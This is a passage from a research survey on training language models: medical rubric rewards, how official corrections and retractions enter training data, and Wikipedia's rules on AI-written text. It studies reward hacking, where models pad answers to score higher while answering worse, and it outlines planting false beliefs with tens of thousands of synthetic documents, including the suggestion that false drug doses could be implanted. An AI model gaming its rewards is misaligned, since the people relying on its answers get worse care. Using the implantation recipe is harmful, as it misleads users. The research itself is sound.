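The weights add up to 5.3. The pitfall is phrased so that avoiding the mistake earns points, and the reward is therefore the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. (HealthBench divides by the positive points only.)

During training the model writes 16 answers to the question, and the AI judge marks each one. Training then compares the answers with one another, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Each answer gets an advantage:

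$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{its reward} - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

The update makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the words in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Larger advantages, positive or negative, have more effect. Training then continues with other questions.

This example uses four invented answers instead of 16. The first is complete. The second is short and safe. It recommends 150 mEq, explains why the correction should be partial and warns against going too fast. The third correctly calculates 780 mEq but dangerously recommends all of it, with no warning. The last only tells the patient to see a doctor. The fourth criterion requires two things, and the third answer has only the calculation. A strict judge would give it no credit for that criterion, but a lenient one might not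 notice the omission.

| Answer | Reward, strict judge | Advantage | Reward, lenient judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 | +1.6 | 1.00 | +1.5 |
| Short and safe | 0.49 | −0.1 | 0.49 | −0.2 |
| Full dose, no warning | 0.38 | −0.4 | 0.51 | −0.1 |
| "See a doctor" | 0.17 | −1.1 | 0.17 | −1.3 |

Either way, the update mainly favours the complete answer, as it should. But with the lenient judge, an answer recommending about five times the safe dose scores higher than a short answer with the right dose. If the model never wrote the complete answer, training with this judge would push it towards the dangerous answer.

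### What rubrics gained

Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters this way. Their best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark out of ten, instead of adding up the criteria. The resulting model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on marks out of ten given without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

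GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that 31% may reflect how it grades rather than better medical answers. The science result doesn't have this weakness because the questions have fixed answers.

They also compared ways of using expert material from about 3,500 HealthBench questions. Fine-tuning on the experts' written answers gave a score of 20.4% on separate questions. Training on the physicians' own rubrics gave 34.8%, and training on rubrics that a model had drafted from reference answers gave 35.9%. When the model drafted rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%. The experts' knowledge helped, but a model could extract much of it from an answer. Written answers therefore seem more useful for drafting rubrics than as examples to imitate.

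### What doctors' edits add

Lyu and colleagues tested the physicians' contribution more directly. For each of their 7,034 questions, GPT-5.1 drafted rubric criteria after seeing both answers and the physicians' majority choice. A physician then flagged criteria that were wrong, vague or missing, and a second physician checked the changes. If the two disagreed, the rubric went through review again. About three-quarters of the rubrics passed the first time.

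They then trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter model on the different rubrics. The last two columns below come from LLMEval-Med, a separate medical test.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench-Hard | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Machine drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts edited by doctors | 51.0 | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
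| Doctors' principles, same questions | 51.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Doctors' principles, 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

The machine drafts alone accounted for 16 of the 17.7 points gained on HealthBench-Hard. Editing mattered more on the full HealthBench, where it added 4.1 points to the drafts' 6.3, and it produced the whole gain in reasoning. The unedited drafts did better than the edited ones on safety and ethics. Lyu and colleagues write that the doctors' work made safety-critical behaviour such as triage more consistent, but these scores don't support that.

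The comparison probably understates what doctors contribute overall, because it measures only the value of editing, and even the "machine" drafts started from three physicians' votes. Each score also seems to come from a single training run, so a gap as small as 1.7 points could be chance.

Doctors can't edit a rubric for every question, so Lyu and colleagues looked for patterns in the edits and worked with physicians to distill them into 119 principles, each tied to a kind of situation. Under one principle, when a serious question needs a physical examination, the answer should state its limits, avoid a definite diagnosis or dose, and suggest a low-risk next step. GPT-5.1 then classified 16,872 questions that no doctor had seen, looked up the principles that matched each one, and turned them into rubric criteria.

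The extra questions raised the HealthBench-Hard score from 24.4 to 27.2. Some of that gain may come simply from having more questions, since Lyu and colleagues found that a wider range of questions helped even with the same amount of computation. The comparison lacks a model trained on plain machine drafts for the same extra questions, which would have separated the two effects.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google, built a similar resource. A physician-led panel reviewed 4,000 real user questions and wrote over 100 reusable yes-or-no criteria. Software picks the relevant criteria for each new question. Using these criteria as a training reward raised some models' HealthBench scores by up to two-thirds.

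Models trained with rubrics written without doctors can also score well. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had three models propose criteria independently and kept only those that all three supported. With this method and further changes to the scoring, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 6.3 to 39.0 on HealthBench-Hard, well above the 27.2 in the table. Doctors seem almost unnecessary for raising that score, but a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer.

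### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a model trained on rubrics that answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters, or several pages. The reply failed both criteria that physicians had agreed on for this case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

The experiment behind this example measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on the criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria, agreed on by physicians and not used in training. After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two AI judges that saw the answers without any rubric also preferred the model from before this training, one in about two-thirds of medical comparisons and the other in 94%.

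Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Rubric Dropout*, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a weak judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one marked the same answers to HealthBench-Hard questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the weaker judge's kept climbing to 72%. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but if it were merely harsher, its scores would have been lower throughout rather than falling while the weaker judge's rose.

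### Lenient judges and incomplete rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of reward hacking. The judge may give credit that an answer doesn't deserve, or the rubric may leave out something important.

To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers asked three leading models to check the criteria for which a model had newly earned credit. With a weak judge, all three rejected 39% of the new credits early in medical training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of the undeserved credits were for answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion, the same mistake the lenient judge made in the bicarbonate example.

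A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. The three leading models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness after training, but 0.9 points lower for accuracy and 2.9 points lower for concision.

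The likely reason is that 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what an answer should mention than to foresee every way it could mislead. Physicians seem somewhat better at this than models. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, 22.5% of the weight depends on an answer being correct or leaving something out. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the machine-written pitfalls from their rubrics made no difference to the result, and suggest that anticipating mistakes takes human experience. If so, a doctor's time may be better spent specifying what an answer must not do than what it should include.

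*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. When criteria are summed, a model can miss the one decision that matters and recover the points by meeting easy, minor criteria. The paper illustrates this with small edits to the untrained model's answers. Naming another relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless, risky test did not lower it at all.

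Both explanations seem partly right. Keeping the wording of the criteria and changing only how they combine recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so summing causes some of the loss but not most of it. The effect also varied by subject. In the same experiments, appropriateness fell most in medicine, fell less in science and general conversation, and rose in creative and other writing. Almost all of this evidence comes from AI judges and fairly small models, so the exact sizes of the effects may not carry over to the largest models.

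### Remedies

Making answers shorter doesn't solve the problem. A length limit cut them by 42% but left appropriateness at 27.1. Changing the weights didn't help either, and a penalty for drifting from the original model helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

Grouping the criteria works better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes having a model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. A group earns points only if the answer meets every criterion in it, and each group has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. In the bicarbonate example, the right dose and the warning could form one group, so a correct calculation would no longer make up for a dangerous recommendation. Grouping raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Asking the judge for one mark on the whole rubric did about as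 well, which is consistent with *Rubrics as Rewards*, where that version performed best. Neither method came near the untrained model's 54.1.

Yang and colleagues instead leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick is rewarded every time. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The method mostly slows the decline. In medicine, stopping the ordinary training at its peak would have done at least as well, but finding that peak required a judge that cost 20 times as much.

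Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper way to find the point in training where quality peaks. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods shrinks while the model is still learning what the rubric asks for. In their runs, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the quality peak measured with the three leading models.

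Another option is to penalize errors, since an ordinary yes-or-no criterion treats a false statement the same as a missing one. Zhu and colleagues had the judge score each criterion 1 for correct, 0 for missing and −1 for wrong, and the score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 32.7 to 36.4. Because the points are summed, two correct statements and one false one still score the same as one correct statement and two omissions. Other proposals change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs its defects before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

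Fine-tuning on written answers, the oldest method in these experiments, produced the best appropriateness score. Using answers from the same public collection as the rubrics, it reached 66.3, above the untrained model. Training a model to imitate whole answers doesn't reward it for each separate point it includes, so it encourages padding much less. This method also raised coverage about as much as the grouped rubrics did, but it worsened some other results, including a 12-point drop on the science test for a larger model.

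## How corrections and contradictory evidence enter training data

An expert's answer can become wrong within a year because a regulator corrects a rule, a journal retracts a trial, or new evidence changes the recommended treatment. Such a change can affect a language model only if it gets into the model's training data or prompt. By then the old version is usually in the training data already, often in many copies.

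### Routes into the training data

An EU directive requires employers to keep records of road transport workers' hours for at least two years. The French text originally said at least one year, and the EU published an official correction, called a corrigendum. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found the uncorrected wording both in a legal dataset used for training and on the web.

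A developer could replace the faulty document with the EU's consolidated version, which already includes the correction. (On Wikipedia, volunteers make such corrections directly in the articles.) A fabricated trial has no correct version, so the developer can only delete it. Either way, the fix applies only to the copies the developer finds. A developer could remove all of Fujii's granisetron papers from a medical corpus and still leave reviews and lecture notes that repeat his doses.

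Another option is to keep the old text and attach a notice or a date. Some developers already label training documents for other reasons. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source in front of each pretraining text, which makes the words that follow easier to predict. A note that a text is out of date could go in the same place.

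The developer can also add new documents, such as the corrigendum or articles explaining it. The old text stays, so the model learns from both. Fine-tuning on corrected examples is more direct. The developer might write 20 versions of the question about drivers' records, each with the answer "two years". The model may then learn little beyond how to answer that question.

### From clinical trials to a training corpus

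Observations can also go back into training. In the simplest case, a laboratory tests a model's predictions and adds the results to the data for the next model. With chatbots, the path is usually longer and often unplanned. For example, a trial appears in a journal, a review combines it with other trials, and the review ends up in a developer's corpus.

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched the published training corpus of the model OLMo 2 for reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of trials on a medical question. They found all the reviews they were looking for. Cochrane often updates its conclusions. In 2011, for example, its reviewers concluded that only larger trials could show whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had enough evidence to say that the drugs may reduce the risk, though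 perhaps only slightly.

The results from patients reached the training set, but it mentioned the older reviews more often, probably because they had had more time to spread. Vladika and colleagues suspected that this teaches models outdated medicine. They found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and the verdict had changed in 512 of them. They then asked eight models whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time.

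A model guessing at random among three verdicts would give the outdated one a third of the time. All eight models also did poorly when the latest verdicts counted as correct. OLMo 2 did slightly better on the latest verdicts than on the outdated ones, even though its corpus contains more old reviews than new ones. The study shows how clinical findings get into training data, but it's weaker evidence that models favor the older ones.

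### Official corrections that never arrived

Gracia looked more systematically at corrections, covering EU corrigenda, verified corrections to Internet standards, and retractions of scientific papers. For EU law, Gracia collected corrections to the French, Italian or English version of an act and searched for the affected passages in EurlexResources, a public dataset of EU acts. For 2,082 corrections, the search results showed whether the dataset had the wrong or the corrected wording. It still had the wrong wording for 1,989 of them (95.5%), probably because it holds acts as first published. Gracia checked 337,204 of its documents and found no corrigenda.

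Many of these errors are harmless. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable category, and without it the number falls to 20.

Gracia also searched three other public datasets:

| Corrections | Where Gracia searched | Errors still present |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | EurlexResources (legal texts) | 1,989 of 2,082 |
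| EU law | FineWeb-2 (web pages) | At least 124 of 1,764 |
| Internet standards | Sample of FineWeb (web pages) | At least 60 of 2,321 |
| Retracted papers | peS2o (scientific papers) | About 12,200 of 38,422 |

The web figures are minimums, because Gracia read only a few pages for each correction. Of the 124 errors in EU law, 113 were on sites outside the EU's control, where an official correction has no effect. The figure for Internet standards is the least reliable, because it counts pages that a crawler saved more than a month after someone had reported the error, and only two of the 60 cases remain under a stricter dating rule.

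To find out what models had learned, Gracia wrote 59 questions about serious corrections and put them to five models without giving them any documents. Of the 295 answers, 167 gave neither the original nor the corrected version, and only one stated that the model did not know. Of the 127 that gave one of the two versions, 57 (45%) were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 31% to 60%. All five models described a safety test for food-contact plastics as optional, as in the original text, although the corrected text makes it mandatory.

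These results have serious limits. One AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did the readings, wrote the questions and judged the answers, and the only human reviewer was a law student who checked a few examples. Six of the study's quality controls failed, including one on the search behind the 95.5% figure. Gracia changed that search's rule after reading the failed cases, and the new rule then got 30 out of 30 right. Gracia also co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool used in the study and has filed patent applications. But Gracia registered each step in advance, reported the failures and published the data, so others can repeat the searches. The counts of errors in datasets therefore seem more trustworthy than the results about models' answers.

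The study also doesn't show that the datasets caused the wrong answers. Gracia expected a model trained on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources to prefer the wrong wording at least 5 percentage points more often than the general model it was built from. The legal model preferred the wrong wording in 53.0% of pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

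### Retracted papers

Gracia searched peS2o for retracted papers and found about a third of them. For health and biology papers, the share was nearly half. In a sample of 145 that Gracia checked, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus.

A retracted paper isn't necessarily false. According to their retraction notices, 27% of the matches were retracted for errors or unreliable results, 7% for fabricated or falsified data, and another 11% for plagiarism. A plagiarised result may well be correct. Deleting the papers also wouldn't remove the false claims. In a separate sample of 397 retracted papers, 53% were cited a year or more after retraction, so newer papers may repeat their claims.

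*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, April 2026) tested three models on 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Thelwall gave the models, which had no web access, each paper's title and abstract and asked whether a journal had retracted it. All the retractions were at least nine months older than the models' training data, and the publicity gave the models a good chance of having seen them. The models still answered "not retracted" for 82%, 84% and 88% of the papers.

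All three models identified the same 14 papers as retracted. Independent guessing at the same rates would have produced less than one such match on average, so the correct answers weren't luck. But the reasons they gave were usually wrong. One model attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, which the official notice doesn't mention.

The test may understate what the models had learned. They often explained that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, seemingly treating the question as one about the supplied text. Judging the paper's quality wouldn't have helped, because when Thelwall asked whether papers in eight journals had clear errors, they reported errors in well over half of them. The models seldom called a valid paper retracted, doing so in 0.11% of usable answers when given the full text.

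### What a date or a label changes

The models in Gracia's test may have answered wrongly because their training data lacked the correction, or because it contained both versions and they couldn't distinguish which one applied. Gracia therefore showed the five models both versions of each passage and asked which was correct. They chose the corrected one 53% of the time, close to chance, and naming the act made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second.

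Gracia then labeled each passage with its date and whether it was the original act or the corrigendum. With these labels, the four larger models chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest did so 65% of the time. The test was easy because the prompt nearly gave away the answer, but it shows that a few words of metadata can supply information the passage lacks.

Language models recognise corrections more reliably than they apply them. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully applied them in only 77.9% of its answers. The other answers had faults such as a missing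 condition or the wrong strength of recommendation. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, recognised 94.5% of the cases in which one recommendation had replaced another, but fully applied only 41.1%.

Two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, chosen to include many difficult cases, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically wrong. When told to prioritize the new evidence, the model repeated outdated advice somewhat less often, but Zeng and colleagues saw no clear increase in fully correct updates.

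In both studies the model had the correction in its prompt. Labels inside training data could have different effects, and they carry their own risk. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions where the note "(Reward: 5)" always marked the right option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time on one standard test. Without the note the models still got most answers right, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. A model trained on data where the label "corrected" is always accurate might likewise accept any false statement with that label.

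Labels can also help trace an answer to its source. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) put an identifier in each training document and taught a model to cite the identifier along with its answer. The method worked reasonably well on short invented biographies. If it also worked on real text, a developer could check whether anyone had since corrected the document behind an answer.

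### How training settles a conflict

Most training documents have no such labels, so the model has to deal with contradictions in some other way. Frequency is the starting point. Suppose that a share *q* of the documents that state the rule on drivers' records say "two years" and the rest say "one year". If the model gives "two years" a probability of *p*, its average loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, is

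$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when *p* = *q*. With one corrected copy among ten, the model should learn to say "two years" with 10% probability. A chatbot that always gives its most likely answer would say "one year" every time.

Labels don't automatically change this. If each document began with "original" or "corrected", the model could learn to complete the sentence differently after each label. But a user's question has no label, and the model's answer is then an average over the labels:

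$$P(\text{two years}) = P(\text{original})\,P(\text{two years} \mid \text{original}) + P(\text{corrected})\,P(\text{two years} \mid \text{corrected})$$

If 10% of the documents are labeled "corrected" and only those say "two years", the result is again 10%. To benefit from the labels, the developer would also have to add "corrected" to the prompt, or train the model further to answer as if the label were there.

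Real models don't exactly match the frequencies in their training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution.

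When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the preference for the truth disappeared. The 86-million-parameter model's preference for the correct solution was 49%, seemingly just under half because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. In another experiment with a different kind of false rule, the correct solution kept a small advantage, so consistency isn't the whole explanation. Still, the result is worrying for cases like Fujii's suspiciously consistent trials, because training may not cancel out a systematic falsehood the way it may partly cancel out random mistakes by many authors.

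The style of a text can also affect which of two conflicting facts a model favors. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people, so that the model could know nothing about them beforehand, and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. For each person they wrote five short biographies in one style, such as a newspaper report, and five with different facts in another style, such as a novel. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all the biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to the two versions of each fact.

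The model favored the newspaper version over the novel 64% of the time and over social media posts 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. It favored text with good spelling over text full of mistakes about 60% of the time. It still favored newspapers over novels when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so it wasn't just matching styles. In another family of models, larger models more strongly favored newspapers over social media.

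Li and colleagues then asked where such preferences come from. They began some biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. For one group of people, they added biographies without a source and varied how many agreed with newspaper A rather than newspaper B. For a second group, the model saw only one biography from each newspaper, and the two gave conflicting facts. When nine in ten of the added biographies agreed with A, the model clearly preferred A's version for the second group as well. When the added biographies were split evenly, it showed almost no preference. The same method could erase or even reverse the preference for newspaper style over novels.

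A model that learns to discount sources which contradict the majority might also discount corrigenda, because a corrigendum is meant to contradict a text that has had longer to spread. Li and colleagues did not test this, and the formal style of official notices may make a model less likely to discount them.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that a source's past reliability can affect how much a model later learns from it. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra" and on questions and answers about xyz. Every definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.

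In the second stage, the model trained on new definitions without questions, so only the tag suggested whether to rely on them. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but persisted across 20 repetitions. On one test, however, a third tag that was new to the model led to better results than the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

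Models can favor a claim that is repeated often over one from a better source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, put conflicting claims in the prompts of 13 models and found that most preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. But repeating the claim from the weaker source could reverse the preference. The study tested how models use claims in a prompt, not how they learn from training data, but it suggests that one official correction may not outweigh many copies of the error.

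A model that gives the corrected answer may still retain the old one. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models on pairs of biographies that contradicted each other on one fact, then tracked how the prediction changed from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, confidence in a single answer grew at first, as it did in a model trained without contradictions. It then fell in the last eight layers as probability moved to the competing answer. Swapping in signals from another prompt or model sometimes changed the answer, but this worked much less well for real people and events than for invented ones. This is a reason to be cautious about all the experiments that use invented biographies.

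### How deeply a model takes in a new claim

A correction should change more than the answer to one question. If the retention period for drivers' records changes from one year to two, the model should also apply the new period when it plans an archive or writes software that deletes old files. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use the term "belief depth" for how far an added claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They measured it by planting 24 false claims, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3.

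The false claims fell into four classes, according to how hard they should be to accept:

| Class | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has seen |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports |
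| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each claim, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, with reasons and consequences. Another model turned this description into 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, which totaled about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 per claim. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages to keep the model being trained from bringing the claim up everywhere, then fine-tuned it on the mixture.

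One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the model tasks that depended on the temperature without asking about it. They had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. To test robustness, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked the model to find the error in a text, and had another model argue against it over four turns.

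The model mostly retained the claims from the first three classes, using them in the indirect tasks and defending them in debate, sometimes by citing details from the invented documents. In a test with another model, longer reasoning made no consistent difference. Putting the claim in the prompt instead produced similar results on the indirect tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure. A method that edits the network's weights directly did badly throughout.

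Egregious claims were less stable. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A test of the models' internal activity also distinguished most of the planted claims from genuine knowledge. It failed only on the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the training data ended.

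According to the appendix, claims usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents kept helping with the least plausible ones. When the researchers repeated only 2,000 different documents, the model's acceptance of one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%. Variety mattered most for the indirect tasks. Paraphrases of a single description were enough for direct questions, but the model then used the claim much less elsewhere. Fine-tuning on conversations instead of documents worked just as well, as long as the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words.

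Surprisingly, the apparent credibility of the source made almost no difference. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them, left the results about the same. Credibility did matter in the biography experiments, but there the model had to choose between two sources, whereas all 40,000 documents here agreed with one another.

Other results suggest that training on documents doesn't always instil beliefs deeply enough. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They were meant to keep a model that later learned to cheat on its training tasks from misbehaving in other ways, but they didn't work. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer resources, in which documents train a model to adopt whatever facts its prompt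 supplies. It worked better than ordinary prompting, but the resulting beliefs held up less well under argument than those learned directly from documents.

### True corrections that look false

In these experiments, a claim is plausible if it fits what the model has already learned, whether or not it is true. Slocum and colleagues could partly predict how well training would implant a claim from the probability the model gave it before training. A true correction that contradicts most of the training data should therefore be hard to implant for the same reason as the false law of gravity. The claims in their main experiments were all false, so they did not test this directly, but the training process does not distinguish true documents from false ones.

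Most everyday corrections should be relatively easy for a model to learn. A correction saying that employers must keep records for two years, or that 1 mg of granisetron is usually enough, contradicts particular texts but not basic science. A discovery that overturns a principle found in thousands of textbooks would be harder, because adding one retraction notice to the training data would have little effect. The developer would probably need thousands of consistent and varied documents that explain why the old view was wrong and what follows from the new one.

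Experts could help by working out the consequences of a correction instead of just stating it. They should also test the model with indirect questions, because it might give the new answer when asked about the discovery but still rely on the old principle when planning an experiment. If a test contains only the direct question, or if its reference answer is out of date, nobody will notice the error.

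The same method implants falsehoods equally well. The documents about baking cakes at 450°F worked because they were clear, varied and consistent, and documents about a false medical dose could be too. For about $80, an anaesthetist misled by Fujii's papers could have a model write 40,000 documents recommending the higher doses, and a model trained on them would probably pass the tests of belief depth.

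## How community review works as a source of data

Volunteers on public websites choose what to correct, so they can find errors that no developer was looking for. Paid reviewers check only what a developer sends them, so if nobody at the company suspects that a drug dose is wrong, nobody will ask an anaesthetist about it. Volunteers also argue in public, which leaves a record of why a text changed, and they can change it again when new evidence appears. However, the developer has no say in who reviews the text, what those reviewers know or whether anyone reviews it at all.

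### Wikipedia

Anyone can edit most articles on Wikipedia. The site keeps every earlier version, so an editor who sees a bad change can restore the old text within seconds, which Wikipedians call a revert. Editors who disagree can argue on the article's discussion page. A sentence that has survived for years in a popular article has probably passed many informal checks. One in an obscure article may have had none, though the two look the same in a training corpus.

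According to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*, Wikipedia articles must be objective, use reliable and verifiable third-party sources, and contain no original research. An anaesthetist who has seen 1 mg of granisetron work in hundreds of patients can't use that experience as a source, but can cite Carlisle's analysis. Before the retractions, another editor could have cited Fujii's trials in good faith. Volunteers check that a source supports the sentence, but they depend on the published literature being right.

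Developers have long given Wikipedia more weight than ordinary web text. To train GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI went through English Wikipedia about 3.4 times but used less than half of a much larger collection of web pages. An error on Wikipedia, or its correction, can therefore reach a model several times, even before counting the sites that copy it.

Edits also affect chatbots without any retraining, because many chatbots search the web. Sage Ross, a longtime editor, said in a panel discussion that chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, and that even obscure articles have become targets for people promoting a product or a cause. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports the discussion. (Wiki Education, where Ross is chief technology officer, helps teachers to use Wikipedia in their courses.)

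### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

In November 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a short guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in full in Willison, 2025). It did not cover adding AI-written paragraphs to existing articles. On 20 March 2026, they replaced it with a broader rule against using these models to generate or rewrite article content. The vote was 40 to 2, and according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, complaints about AI text had been overwhelming editors. Under two exceptions, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), editors may still use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing or to translate articles from other languages. The German Wikipedia had already voted for a comprehensive ban by a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's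 *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

The main problem is linking a sentence to its source. Ross said that current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to connect a specific claim to a specific source. An article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* had AI-written passages citing German and French publications that were real but off topic, and the French one was about a different species. The example comes from 蕃新聞's *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (2026), a Taiwanese report on WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that has looked for AI-written text since 2023.

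These volunteers start from a suspicious phrase, check whether the cited source supports the sentence, and then look through the editor's other recent additions. Detection software can suggest where to look, but people sometimes write like a chatbot and detectors make mistakes, so even a very high AI score isn't valid grounds for deleting an article under the fast procedure. Checking a footnote can take much longer than the few seconds a model needs to write a false one, because the volunteer may have to read a paper in German.

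Ross also describes a loss that is harder to measure. Editors used to judge how far to trust a stranger by whether the writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. A model can now produce such writing for anyone, so editors have to check claims they might once have let through.

Some AI text gets past Wikipedia's volunteers. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, found that some of the AI text a detector flagged in students' work had already been in the Wikipedia articles they were editing. Wikipedia probably still has a much smaller share of AI text than the rest of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) puts the share of crawlable web pages with AI-generated text at about one in four in August 2026, rising by about 8 percentage points a year. As that share grows, a large body of text that people wrote and others checked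 becomes more useful to developers, if the volunteers can keep enforcing their rule.

### Question-and-answer sites

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions. Readers vote answers up or down, comment on mistakes and edit old answers, and the asker can mark the answer that solved the problem. That mark is often better evidence than an opinion, because the asker has usually run the code. The content is licensed for reuse and became one of the most widely used technical collections for training language models.

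Few people now add to it. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives counts from the site's own public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

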